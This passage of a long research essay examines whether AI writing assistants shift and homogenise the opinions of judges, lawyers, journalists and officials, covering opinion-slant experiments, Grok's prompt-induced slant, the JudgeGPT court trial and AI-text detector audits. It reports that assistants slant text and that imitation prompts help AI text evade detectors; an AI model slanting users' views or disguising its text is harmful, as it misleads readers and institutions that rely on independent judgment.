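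Neither study measured whether the writers' own opinions changed. But ordinary models slant texts, and strongly slanted assistants shift users' views, so I think it is reasonable to infer that ordinary assistants also change opinions. The effect is probably smaller than half a point, because an ordinary assistant rarely argues one side in as many as 86 percent of its sentences.

Deliberate slants do exist outside the laboratory. Tsirtsis and colleagues also examined a feature on the social network X that uses the model Grok to explain posts. They ran its published instructions on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's explanatory claims supported the post's stance 35 percent of the time when the post was pro-choice and more than half the time when it was pro-life. When the researchers removed a line asking for insights "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", the difference was no longer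 statistically significant. A court's assistant also runs on written instructions. The judges of England and Wales share a library of prompts, and a poorly worded line in it could unintentionally tilt many drafts.

### Warnings and other remedies

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's slant before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift in opinion. Williams-Ceci had expected the warning to work, since similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation. Readers can look up a false claim and reject it, but a suggestion about the death penalty may be accurate and still influence writers by keeping them from thinking of other points.

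Röttger and colleagues tested more specific warnings on 669 new writers. Some, for instance, had to acknowledge a warning that AI tends to make their political opinion seem more extreme, which most writers in the main study had said they would not want. The warned writers edited no more than the others and chose the AI paragraph about as often.

Changing the assistant worked better. Telling it to preserve the writer's stance had no significant effect, but another method reduced the exaggeration of people's stances by 55 percent. The model wrote several versions, and software trained on earlier readers' ratings picked the one likely to seem closest to the writer's own position. However, writers preferred the AI paragraph only 49 percent of the time, down from 59 percent, because the chosen versions also made them seem less confident and less clear. A company that competes for users therefore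 has little reason to adopt this method, but a court service buying an assistant for its judges might, since it doesn't need them to enjoy the drafts.

Naaman writes down his thoughts before asking AI for help, according to Science News. Birss similarly shows Copilot a finished judgment. Both practices fit what Bhat and colleagues observed, because a writer who has already worked out an argument has no unfinished thought for a suggestion to displace. Bhat and colleagues also propose keeping suggestions that could change the topic or framing out of the text, perhaps in a sidebar. Writing first and separating these suggestions are both plausible ideas that would be inexpensive to test.

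### Expertise, stakes and time

The participants in these experiments were members of the public who wrote for a few minutes and lost nothing if they changed their minds. A judge is trained, hears hours of opposing argument, and must give reasons that a higher court may examine. Röttger and colleagues accept that people with more at stake might edit more carefully.

Expertise may protect people from AI's influence less than experts expect. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026), an essay for scientists, collects older experiments on professional judgment. In one, German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence, and the number influenced their choice. In another, real estate agents relied on a manipulated asking price as heavily as students did, but mostly denied it, while the students admitted it. Requarth argues that spotting a wrong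 suggestion is a different skill from noticing that one's sense of the problem has changed. A judge could correct every error in a draft on the protest order and still not notice that it treats the case as a matter of balance.

These experiments concern numbers, however, and when a judge's sentence moves toward the number on a dice roll, that is not a change in the judge's opinion about punishment. Requarth also says that nobody has run the study he most wants, which would follow scientists who use AI in their own field and look for shifts they have not noticed. A trial described in the next section examined judges' language on gender and religion after they received an assistant.

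Knowing the topic might protect users from an assistant's influence more than general expertise does. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), whose participants talked with a chatbot instead of writing with one, separately analyzed people who said they had no prior knowledge of the topic. On policies that conservatives support, Democrats in this group moved toward the chatbot's side whichever way it leaned, while Republicans did not move significantly. This analysis leaves out the people who did know the topic, so it cannot show whether knowledge protects against influence.

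It is also unclear how long the shifts last. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions weeks before the task and shortly after it, but not later. Dolan notes that the change might fade, or might build up with repeated use. The shift would have to last to affect rulings that a judge later writes without help.

### When a shift makes people more alike

A shift toward one model's position and a loss of diversity are different effects. Suppose a ministry lawyer, a judge and an editor each rate how lawful the order on marches is, from 0 to 100, and approve it if their rating is above 50. The table shows how four invented assistants would change their views.

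| Assistant | Lawyer | Judge | Editor | Average | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 45 | 25 | 50 | 55 |
| Adds 10 to every rating | 90 | 55 | 35 | 60 | 55 |
| Pulls everyone a fifth of the way to 80 | 80 | 52 | 36 | 56 | 44 |
| Pulls everyone a fifth of the way to 50 | 74 | 46 | 30 | 50 | 44 |
| Pulls each a fifth of the way to the nearer end | 84 | 36 | 20 | 47 | 64 |

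Adding 10 to every rating raises the average but leaves the differences between people unchanged. Pulling everyone toward the same point reduces those differences, and if that point is the existing average, a survey that tracks only averages would miss the change. Tsirtsis and colleagues model the opinions people express through an assistant as a weighted average, as Thejaswi and colleagues do for style. The expressed opinion is m x + (1 − m) ν, where x is the person's own opinion, ν is the assistant's position and m is the share of their own opinion that people keep. With m = 0.8 and ν = 80, this formula gives the third row of ratings.

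Adding 10 to every rating leaves the three people as far apart as before, but the judge now approves the order, so two of the three checks pass it instead of one. A shift can therefore weaken the checks without reducing diversity if it moves someone from objecting to approving.

The experiments by Jakesch and Williams-Ceci found changes in the average opinion, which fit either the second or the third row. Other results suggest a pull toward a common point. In Röttger and colleagues' study, AI help made the writers who had sounded least confident seem 18 points more confident, but raised the most confident writers by less than 3 points. Readers' impressions of different writers became more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities they rated. In Bhat and colleagues' analysis, each group with an assistant wrote about a narrower range of topics than the people who wrote alone.

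Assistants make their users' opinions more alike only if they lean the same way for everyone. In the social media experiment, the supportive and critical assistants pushed their two groups apart, and a ministry and a newspaper whose tools leaned in opposite directions would disagree more than before. An assistant that strengthens whatever its user already believes would also push people apart, as in the last row. Röttger and colleagues found greater extremity, which suggests this effect, so people's positions may move apart while their tone becomes more uniform.

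Tsirtsis and colleagues also calculated what happens when people keep reading one another's AI-edited posts, assuming that people repeatedly average their original opinion with the opinions they read. If everyone gives their original opinion 30 percent of the weight and influences others equally, the six-point shift in the third row eventually grows to 9.5 points. In simulations on real social networks, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the initial one. Judges do not average the opinions in newspapers, so these multiples don't apply to courts. But an assistant's slant can reach people who never use one. When Röttger and colleagues showed the paragraphs to 7,996 new readers, the AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than paragraphs people had written alone. The advantage came from the paragraphs in which AI had most changed how the writer came across.

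## Trials with working judges, lawyers and officials

Unlike the researchers described so far, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested an assistant called JudgeGPT with judges deciding real cases, in *Courts of Tomorrow*. Their trial is mainly relevant to the fourth claim behind the general worry, that professionals use assistants deeply enough to affect their work.

### A national trial in Pakistan's courts

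Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its trial courts had about 1.9 million pending cases in 2024. Mehmood and colleagues worked with the country's Federal Judicial Academy to recruit 1,559 volunteers, about half of all trial judges, and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group of 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and a course on using it in judicial work. Another 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The other 182 took only the general course. The first group was the largest because many judges wanted the training.

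The targeted course had six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with homework and a final project. Judges practiced legal research, summarizing and drafting with JudgeGPT. The teachers stressed that it can invent citations and that judges must check its output against the sources.

The targeted course led judges to use the tool much more than the general course did. After 40 weeks, judges who took the targeted course had sent an average of more than 200 prompts each, compared with fewer than 50 for those who took the general course. The number of people who logged in at least once a month later fell from a peak of 692 in March 2025 to 234 by May 2026, although more than 1,500 had accounts. Some judges may have lost interest, and others may have switched to better tools.

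In the follow-up survey, 55 percent of the control group said they used generative AI at least once or twice a week, and the targeted course raised use at that rate by about 13 percentage points. The trial therefore compares judges who use AI more with judges who use it less, and probably understates the effects of using AI at all.

### Ten passages for each question

JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models and searches 128,292 court opinions and 943 Pakistani statutes before answering. The researchers split these documents into passages of about 1,000 tokens. The software turns the judge's question into search terms and ranks the passages with BM25, a standard formula that gives a passage a higher score if it contains the search terms more often, with extra weight for rare terms. The software adds the ten best-matching passages to the question, and the model writes an answer with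 footnotes that link to the sources. Hidden instructions tell the model to cite only the cases it receives.

That instruction guards against invented cases, but it also limits the model to citing authorities in the ten passages. The ranking involves no random draw, unlike the model's choice of words. If two judges' questions produce the same search terms, both get the same ten passages, even if the model words its answers differently.

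In the protest example, a judge who asked about marches and "serious disruption" would get passages containing those words. The most useful precedent on the limits of a minister's power might be about fishing licenses and contain none of them, so every judge who asked that way could miss it. A judge who asked whether the minister had the power to make the order would be more likely to find it. This kind of retrieval makes judges more alike when they ask similar questions, but judges who see different issues in a case will still get different authorities.

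The judges also shared sources before JudgeGPT existed. About 85 percent of the documents in its collection come from easylaw.ai, a database that Pakistani judges commonly use when drafting, and trial judges are supposed to find the same binding precedents. The tool may add little to this overlap. It probably adds most when a judge stops at its answer instead of reading further down the search results or following a citation to an older case.

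Lawyers appearing before these judges did not have JudgeGPT, so they could still raise an authority that it had missed. This is the arrangement discussed earlier, in which a country gives its courts their own tool. But the separation is incomplete, because lawyers and officials can use OpenAI's models through other products.

### More resolved cases, and perhaps better rulings

Districts with more trained judges resolved more cases. Mehmood and colleagues used official records for 2024. They counted only the 487 judges who took the targeted course that spring as trained, although another 492 took it in September and October. They estimate that a district with the median share of trained judges, about 20 percent, resolved 1,848 more cases in a year than it would have with none. That is 6.3 percent of the average district's total. The judges did not report longer hours or a heavier workload.

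The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. The researchers randomly assigned judges rather than districts, so a district's share of trained judges also depends on how many of its judges volunteered. Resolved cases nationwide rose from 3.3 to 5.0 million that year, and uneven growth could distort a comparison between districts. The paper's summary statistics also list 48 as the maximum share of trained judges, although a share cannot exceed 1. A calculation based on the number of trained judges instead also shows an increase, but with a much wider margin of error.

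If the effect is real, it matters a great deal to people who wait years for a ruling, and it gives courts a strong reason to adopt such tools. The researchers calculate that eight judges with JudgeGPT, which costs $6.50 a month per active user to run, could resolve as many cases as ten without it. They describe this as a benchmark, since the trial did not reduce the number of judges. If a court service did cut posts, fewer people would form their own view of cases, and those who remained would share a tool.

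The appeal rate fell in districts with more trained judges, but by less than 1 percent of its average of 19 per 1,000 resolved cases. These appeals stay within the district courts, where a different judge hears them, and it will take years to learn how often higher courts reverse the rulings. The result is some evidence against careless work, because faster but worse rulings should lead to more appeals. It is weaker evidence about correlated error, because people appeal when they or their lawyers see a ground for it. If the judge and the losing side's lawyer both overlook the question of legal power, nobody will appeal on that ground.

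The researchers also ran an AI-text detector on rulings that the judges had submitted. It classified 15 percent of the text in the control group's rulings as AI-generated. The researchers estimate that using JudgeGPT raised this share by 8.5 percentage points for judges with the targeted course and by 28 points for those with the general course. These figures cover only 191 judges, and a test designed for such weak data could not rule out zero effect in either group. If the gap between the two courses is real, judges without targeted training may have used the tool less often but copied more from it.

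To measure quality, the researchers had GPT-5-mini compare rulings each judge wrote before and after the training. It rated the later ruling better in 59 percent of comparisons for judges who used JudgeGPT with targeted training, and in 42 percent for the control group. This result is also only borderline statistically significant. Two Pakistani lawyers checked 90 pairs and agreed with the model's ratings about 71 percent of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73 percent).

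A language model's quality ratings are questionable when the concern is convergence. If GPT-5-mini favors common arguments, as the automatic evaluators in Kim and colleagues' study did, rulings could score higher partly because they had become more conventional. Because the lawyers agreed, this probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, though lawyers may also like conventional rulings.

Finally, the researchers checked whether judges wrote differently about women and Islam, which they thought might happen because language models tend to be socially progressive. GPT-5-mini, the model that had compared the rulings for quality, scored 4,252 of them from 0 to 3 for reasoning biased against women and for appeals to Islamic authority beyond what the case required. Neither score changed significantly. This is some evidence against the kind of opinion shifts found in the previous section's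 experiments, but the assistants in those experiments argued for one side, unlike JudgeGPT. The estimates are also imprecise. The control group's average score for bias against women was 0.26, and the data are compatible with a change of 0.15 in either direction.

### Wording a decision and delegating it

Mehmood and colleagues had a language model classify judges' logged conversations with JudgeGPT by what the judge appeared to want. In nearly 60 percent of the prompts, judges sought information, such as the meaning of a legal term or the deadline for an application. In about a fifth, they asked the tool to word or format something they had already settled. In another fifth, they asked it to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or write the ruling with little guidance beyond the facts. One judge asked whether a man accused of smuggling was entitled to bail. Another described a dispute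 between two brothers over a family business and asked "what should be the fate of case?"

One request in five is a lot of delegation for a tool that leaves every decision to the judge, though it is far from most of the work. The classifier also processed only the prompts, so its results don't show what judges did with the answers. A judge who asks about bail may want a second opinion on a decision already made. Few judges explicitly used the tool as Birss does, and on average only about 4 percent of a judge's conversations asked for feedback on the judge's own draft or reasoning.

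Wording a decision is harder to separate from delegating it than these categories suggest. The classifier's instructions give "The defendant is acquitted. Draft the order." as an example of a task in which the judge has already made every choice. But that request leaves the reasons to the model, and Kim and colleagues found that models' reasons vary much less than people's. Ten judges could therefore decide independently to quash the protest order, each ask for a draft, and sign rulings that give the same reasons and so make the same law for later cases. To get help only with wording, a judge would state that the order is unlawful because Parliament never gave the minister this power, and ask the model to put that in clear prose.

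Requests for information may also affect rulings more than they appear to. When a judge asks what to consider in reviewing a police order, the answer frames the issue, whereas the deadline for an appeal is a fact that should be the same for everyone who asks. Open questions about the law made up an average of 40 percent of each judge's conversations, and the published categories do not separate requests for facts from requests for what to consider.

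Targeted training led judges to use the tool more for improving text and summarizing, and less for open legal questions, than the general course did. Judges who took the targeted course also seemed more likely to make a decision themselves and ask the tool only to carry it out. This makes training a promising remedy, and it did not require a new model.

But the course was meant to prevent errors, not to keep judges independent of one another. Asking fewer open questions should help with both, but asking for more summaries might not, because even an accurate summary can leave things out. Training also raised total use at least fourfold, so the number of delegated tasks per judge could fall only if the delegated share dropped below a quarter of its level among judges who took the general course. A course designed to protect independence could teach judges to list the issues in a case before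 opening the tool, perhaps in one extra lecture.

### Whether the judges became more alike

The trial's main results don't show whether judges came to reason more alike, because none of them compares one judge's rulings with another's. The quality measure compares each judge's later work with the same judge's earlier work, and the other measures compare group averages, which can stay the same even if judges' rulings become more similar. The unchanged scores for language on women and Islam therefore don't settle the question either.

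The appendices don't fill this gap. Before the trial, Mehmood and colleagues registered a plan that listed "argument diversity" among the features of rulings they would analyze. The appendix comparing this plan with the finished study refers readers to a table for the result, but the table covers only readability and the number of references to statutes and precedents. It is also unclear from the plan whether "diversity" meant variety within a ruling or differences between judges.

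The count of references is the closest substitute, but it isn't very reliable. In the main results, judges who used JudgeGPT after targeted training cited about three fewer authorities than the control group's average of 7.4, but the margin of error includes no change. The appendix gives an average of about 124 for what it describes as the same measure. Even a reliable count could not show convergence, because ten judges who each cite seven authorities might cite the same seven or seventy different ones.

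The researchers may already have the material for a better test. The two smaller groups took the same general course, with home assignments and a final project on legal research, and differed only in whether they had JudgeGPT. If their answers survive, someone could count how many different authorities and arguments each group produced on the same task. The difference might be small, because the group with access used the tool little. To measure correlated error directly, researchers could give trained and untrained judges the same case files, each with a hidden legal flaw, and record which flaws each judge missed.

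### Law students and practicing lawyers

An earlier experiment, *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), came closer to comparing readers with one another. In it, 206 students from nine US law schools read three complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. They answered factual questions about each complaint, rated whether the plaintiff should win and explained why. The researchers randomly gave them a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting of the text, both or neither. The highlighting was darker on words that had more influence on the model's summary.

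Highlighting alone cut the average time from 22 minutes to 16. Summaries alone saved no time, and students with both kinds of help were slower than those with highlighting alone. Accuracy was between 85 and 88 percent in all four groups. The help did not change the average rating of the plaintiffs' cases, the length of the explanations or how much they borrowed from the complaint.

The spread of results matters more than the averages for detecting convergence. Nielsen and colleagues found no significant difference in the distribution of accuracy scores, and report that highlighting did not change the distribution of the students' answers. If a shared aid had led many students to the same wrong answer, the distribution of answers should have shown it. In a parallel study with the same participants, they found that highlighting did not change the share of time spent on each part of a complaint,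 but for one complaint it made the pattern of readers' attention less varied. They consider this promising because it might reduce differences in how people work through a document. That may well be an advantage for a firm that wants consistent work, but it might be a drawback for a court that relies on a second reader to notice what the first one missed.

This evidence is encouraging, but it concerns a light form of help. Highlighting leaves the whole document in view and offers no argument to copy. A chatbot that drafts the explanation would be a much harder test of independence. The students did the task in early 2022 with a specialized tool, and the researchers used only complaints whose AI summaries two lawyers had approved.

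Other trials have tested chatbots, mainly for their effects on speed and quality. In one, described by Nielsen and colleagues, Choi and colleagues had 59 law students complete four realistic drafting tasks. Using a language model made the students faster, sometimes much faster, but changed the quality of their work little or not at all. In an earlier study of exams, Choi and Schwarcz found that weaker students gained more than stronger ones, and suggested that AI may even hold back the strongest. That would narrow the range of quality, which is different from making arguments alike, although a lawyer who sees what colleagues miss is likely to be among the strongest. In a field study by Chien and Kim, 202 legal professionals reported that a model made them more productive, but nobody measured their output directly.

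### Prosecutors, civil servants and journalists

Nielsen and colleagues describe a test in a large US city for which Chohlas-Wood and colleagues built an AI tool that hid identifying details about people and places from prosecutors making preliminary charging decisions. The tool was meant to prevent racial bias, but the charges did not change, perhaps because the office had shown no racial disparity to begin with. The design is also relevant to whether prosecutors reason alike, since a tool that filters case files gives every prosecutor the same omissions. Unlike the omissions in a summary, which are usually unintended and unknown to the reader, these were deliberate and the prosecutors knew about them.

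The British government's Copilot trial was far larger than any of the legal experiments. It estimated how much time officials saved but did not check whether their documents had become more alike. The BBC's test with copy from local democracy reporters was meant to make style uniform, so its success does not show whether reporters choose the same facts or angles. None of these tests with prosecutors, officials and journalists measured how similar their arguments were, and none gave people in two of the professions the same assistant and the same question.

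### How judges respond to algorithmic advice

Judges have much longer experience with another kind of computer advice, the risk scores that many American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on these scores and excluded tools that draft documents. They conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on decisions and find no evidence that judges rely on them too much.

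In the first randomized trial in a working court, judges who saw a risk score followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time. Judges with and without the score did not differ significantly in how often they released people who reoffended or were unnecessarily strict with people who did not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite three studies in which judges often departed from the recommendations. In Virginia, the influence of the scores declined over time.

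The 70 percent figure does not show how much judges depended on the recommendation, because they would often have made the same decision without seeing the score. Suppose that unaided judges would agree with the recommendation in 60 percent of cases. They would reach 70 percent agreement by copying it in a quarter of cases and deciding alone in the rest, since 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.7. In the opinion-leader model described earlier, the correlation between two judges' decisions would then be only about 0.06. If unaided agreement were 30 percent, judges would have to copy the recommendation in 57 percent of cases to reach the same 70 percent, and the correlation would be about 0.33.

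A shared score does not always make decisions more uniform. Nielsen and colleagues describe a second trial, in Iowa, where judges who used the score made both lenient and harsh decisions more often. Because a score sorts defendants into groups, it can widen the differences in how defendants are treated while making two judges more likely to treat the same defendant alike. To measure convergence, researchers must compare how different judges decide similar cases, because the overall spread of decisions doesn't show it.

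Departing from the algorithm's recommendations keeps judges' decisions different but does not always improve them. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Virginia judges who departed from the recommendations tended to be harsher toward Black defendants. In another study, of 62 judges, a minority made better decisions than the algorithm, apparently by considering useful details it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little. A system of independent checks needs the better judges because they bring information the shared tool lacks.

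These results may overstate judges' resistance to writing assistants. A risk score is a visible recommendation, and a judge who disagrees can decide otherwise. A draft ruling contains dozens of smaller choices about which facts come first and which question decides the case. If the draft never mentions the minister's power to make the protest order, the judge has no recommendation on that point to reject. The bail judges also had other information about the defendant, while a judge who relies on a summary may not know what it left out.

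Judges were already subject to shared influences before computers advised them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study of bail hearings in which judges said they weighed many factors but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A separate source of advice could make such judges more independent of the prosecution, provided the prosecutor was not using it too.

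## Use of assistants by judges, journalists and officials, and its traces in their texts

The Pakistani judges who tested JudgeGPT had volunteered for a training course, so their habits may be unusual. Surveys and published texts provide evidence about professionals who were not part of an experiment. Surveys can reveal uses that don't show in the text, such as research, but they depend on honest answers. Running AI-text detectors on published texts avoids that problem, but the detectors measure only wording.

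### What judges report

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey emailed in December 2025 to 502 US federal judges, chosen at random from 1,738 bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. Of the 112 who answered, 61.6 percent had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4 percent used one weekly or daily. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* gives the split as about 17 percent weekly and 5 percent daily.

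Legal research was the most common use. Thirty percent of the judges used AI for it, and 15.5 percent used AI to review documents. For clerks and others in their chambers, the judges reported 39.8 and 16.7 percent. Drafting was much rarer, and some judges forbid it. Practice Source's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* quotes one who has a firm policy "against AI generating content of orders, opinions, or communications". Another lets clerks use only the AI in Westlaw, a legal database, and only for research.

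Letting judges use AI for research but not for drafting makes sense if the main danger is a ruling that no judge has thought through. It protects less against judges overlooking the same things, because research determines which precedents and questions a judge considers. The guidance for English judges, by contrast, advises against using AI for legal research.

The American judges also used legal products, such as Westlaw's AI research tool, more often than general chatbots such as ChatGPT. This probably reduces the risk of invented cases. But two companies, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, dominate the market for legal research products, and government lawyers and private firms subscribe to the same databases. In the protest example, the judge and the lawyers on both sides might all start with an answer from the same product. They shared a database before AI too, but they had to decide for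 themselves which cases in the search results mattered. An AI research tool also selects and interprets the cases.

The survey's response rate leaves a lot of room for error. The share of sampled judges who had ever used AI would be 14 percent if none of the 390 who didn't answer had used it, and 91 percent if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but judges who are interested in AI, or worried about it, may well have been more likely to reply. Even without that problem, 112 responses give a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Only six appeals judges answered, so the survey provides almost no information about the people who would have to correct an error that trial judges share.

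The earlier calculation assumed that the three checks share a judgment in 30 percent of cases. The survey does not support a figure that high for American courts in 2025. Thirty percent of judges used AI for research, but most judges who used AI did so monthly or less, and they presumably rejected some of its output. Use may have grown since then, and it may be heaviest in long, technical cases, where a second opinion is most valuable.

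### What journalists and officials report

Journalists seem to use AI mainly at a later stage. In a survey by Radcliffe, over half of journalists used AI to edit their work and about a third used it to generate text (cited in Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*). A reporter who has already investigated a story and asks only for edits has independent knowledge of it. The risk is then that the edits change the meaning, as they did in the student essays, rather than that the reporter fails to ask a question.

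Editing tools can also replace people. In *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with engineers who build news recommendation systems, one engineer said that an in-house chatbot had led to the dismissal of some proofreaders. Proofreaders give a newspaper's text a second reading and sometimes catch more than spelling mistakes. Another interviewee worried that AI summaries might contain words a newspaper would not want to be responsible for. The interviews are evidence that such changes happen, but they don't measure how often.

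Some newsroom uses of AI influence which stories get reported. *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (2025) describes a trial in which a language model filtered possible stories for a reporter looking for new uses of technology. The model removed obvious noise well, but it consistently overrated technically novel, vaguely described ideas and underrated concrete projects that already affected people. The reporter found it less useful for deciding which stories were worth reporting time than for filtering out noise.

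A filter with that tendency might rank a dull notice about police powers below a speculative announcement about surveillance drones. The newspaper would then publish nothing about the notice, and no detector could find the filter's influence, because there would be no text to examine. If rival newspapers filtered the same announcements with similar models, they could all miss the same story. The trial involved one newsroom, so it cannot show whether this happens.

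The available records on officials cover the software agencies have more than how officials use it. US agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, cite more than 2,000 entries for 2024 and more than 3,000 for 2025. The rules exempt the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and auditors have found other agencies' inventories incomplete. An entry can cover anything from one laboratory's image software to a chatbot for a whole department, so the total doesn't show how many officials draft with AI. The British Copilot trial gives more detail about what officials used AI for, which included drafting documents.

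If these patterns are typical, judges mostly research with AI, journalists mostly edit with it, and officials also draft with it. They are therefore less likely to share an error than equal amounts of use would suggest. For example, an assistant that omits the question of legal power from an official's draft might list it when a judge asks for the grounds of challenge. A reporter who only wants shorter sentences gets no legal analysis.

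### How detectors work and err

Language models tend to choose probable words, and many detectors exploit this. The usual measure is perplexity. A detector runs a language model over a text of n tokens and records the probability pᵢ that the model gives to each token, based on the ones before it. Then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A text's perplexity is 4 if a language model assigns every token a probability of one quarter, and 20 if it assigns each one a probability of one twentieth. Low perplexity suggests that a language model wrote the text, but people also write predictable prose, especially when they follow a legal formula or write in a second language.

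Detectors correct for this in different ways. Binoculars compares the text's perplexity with a baseline calculated from the predictions of two language models. GPTZero also measures how much the predictability varies through the text. Pangram doesn't use perplexity. Its developers trained it on examples of human and AI writing, with extra training on human passages that are easy to mistake for AI.

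The research institute Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors. The human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words each, written before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Three leading models wrote 297 passages from short, plain prompts and another 297 after being shown five passages by a real author and told to imitate that author's style.

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Plain AI passages missed | AI imitations missed | AI imitations of scientists missed |
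|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 29% |

In Epoch AI's test, the detector Pangram missed almost half of Gemini's imitations of scientists. Judges have published plenty of prose that a model could imitate, and a clerk could easily give it five old rulings as examples. The test did not include legal writing or passages that mix human and AI text, as working documents often do.

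Even an accurate detector is better at measuring large collections than at judging single texts. Suppose it wrongly flags one human text in 1,000 and catches 90 percent of AI texts. If a tenth of newspaper articles are AI-written, 99 percent of its flags on them will be correct, but if only one court ruling in 1,000 is, more than half of its flags on rulings will be wrong. Researchers who know these error rates can't say which judge used AI, but they can still estimate the AI-written share of each collection as (F − f)/(s − f), where F is the share of texts flagged, f is the share of human texts wrongly flagged and s is the share of AI texts caught.

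A flag also shows the source of the wording, not of the reasoning. A judge who works out every argument and then has an assistant polish the prose may trigger the detector. Another judge might take the whole analysis from a chatbot and rewrite it in her own words, and the detector would find nothing. The flagged share could therefore overstate or understate AI's influence on reasoning.

Most recent audits use Pangram or an open version of it, so their errors may be correlated. Several of Russell's co-authors work for the company that makes Pangram, and the company partly funded Atkinson and O'Bryan's work. There is still reason to trust the general picture, because Pangram flags almost nothing written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and when Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero on 1,000 of their articles, the two detectors agreed on 88 percent.

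### Newspapers

Russell and colleagues ran the AI detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. It classified 5.2 percent as AI-generated and about 4 percent as a mixture of human and AI text, 9.1 percent in all. The combined share was 9.3 percent at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7 percent at larger ones.

Much of this text has little to do with holding anyone to account. Weather had the highest AI score, at 27.7 percent, compared with 5.2 percent for crime and law and 4.3 percent for war. A software-written forecast doesn't make a newspaper less able to investigate a minister. Small papers' reporting on local government matters more, because in many towns no other outlet covers the council or the police. An AI assistant may keep such a paper in business, or it may leave the town with a paper that mostly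 rewords official announcements, and the flags don't show which has happened.

The share of articles that Pangram flagged varied widely by owner. It was more than 15 percent at the chains Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, but less than 1 percent at Hearst. At Boone, Pangram flagged 67.7 percent of science and technology articles.

The researchers also checked facts by hand in 200 articles. They found at least one invented or false claim in 41 of the 100 that Pangram had classified as AI-generated, and in 5 of the 100 it had classified as human. Such errors make each newspaper less reliable, but they aren't necessarily correlated across newspapers, because an invented quotation in one paper won't usually appear in another.

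Readers rarely learn that a newspaper has used AI. In a sample of 200 articles flagged for AI use, drawn from different newspapers, only seven disclosed it. A reader who finds the same argument in two papers therefore can't tell whether two people thought of it separately, or how much weight to give the agreement.

The AI-text detector Pangram flagged 4.56 percent of opinion pieces from the summer of 2025 and 0.71 percent of news articles at *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. The rate for opinion pieces was ten times the rate for news at the *Post*, but less than twice the rate for news at the *Times*. Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, so false flags can't explain the rise.

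Guests such as politicians, executives and scientists, rather than journalists, wrote most of these pieces, and the rate for veteran columnists was below 0.5 percent. The finding is therefore weak evidence that journalists have begun to reason like a language model. But some of the guests were US senators and governors, so it does show that AI text is entering newspapers from the institutions they are supposed to watch. An editor who wants outside views on a government policy might receive one piece from a senator's office and another from a chief executive's office, both drafted with the same assistant.

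Guest columns from 2026 contain more AI text. beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026) summarizes an analysis by the news site Semafor, which ran Pangram on 310 guest submissions to the same three papers over about a month. Ten were at least 80 percent AI-generated and another 40 were partly AI-generated, 16 percent in total. The 2025 figure included staff columnists, so the difference between the two figures is not a precise measure of growth.

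Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Automation*, covered a longer period, from 2020 to late 2024. They first tested detectors on about 17,000 *Washington Post* articles from before 2018 and chose three that made few mistakes, although the weakest still wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the articles as AI-generated. They then examined more than 40,000 articles, counting one as AI-generated only if at least two of the three detectors agreed. After ChatGPT's release, the share rose about tenfold at local outlets, a multiple that is large partly because the share started close to zero. It changed least at major outlets.

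In flagged opinion articles, the first 40 percent of the sentences were the most likely to be AI-generated and the last 20 percent were the least likely. Ansari and colleagues suggest that writers let a model start the piece and write the conclusion themselves. If so, the model may influence the framing, because an opinion piece usually establishes its question in the opening. A writer could reach a personal conclusion about the protest order after a model had already presented it as a choice between safety and free expression. The pattern might also arise because openings use more conventional phrases.

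AI text can also reach a newspaper through its sources. Russell and colleagues found an article that Pangram classified as human-written except for a quotation, which someone had probably produced with AI and sent to the reporter. The Decoder's *New study maps rapid rise of AI-driven writing across professional sectors* reports that by September 2024 language models had written or heavily changed up to 24 percent of press release content. Reporters at rival papers often start from the same release, so AI text in releases is a shared influence even on reporters who never use an assistant.

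### Government documents

Atkinson and O'Bryan ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 3,068 documents from ten series, four American and six Chinese. In 2021, the average share of a document's text that Pangram flagged was near zero in every series. By early 2026, four of the ten series showed statistically significant signs of AI writing, and the average share flagged was 7 percent for the Chinese series and 5 percent for the American ones.

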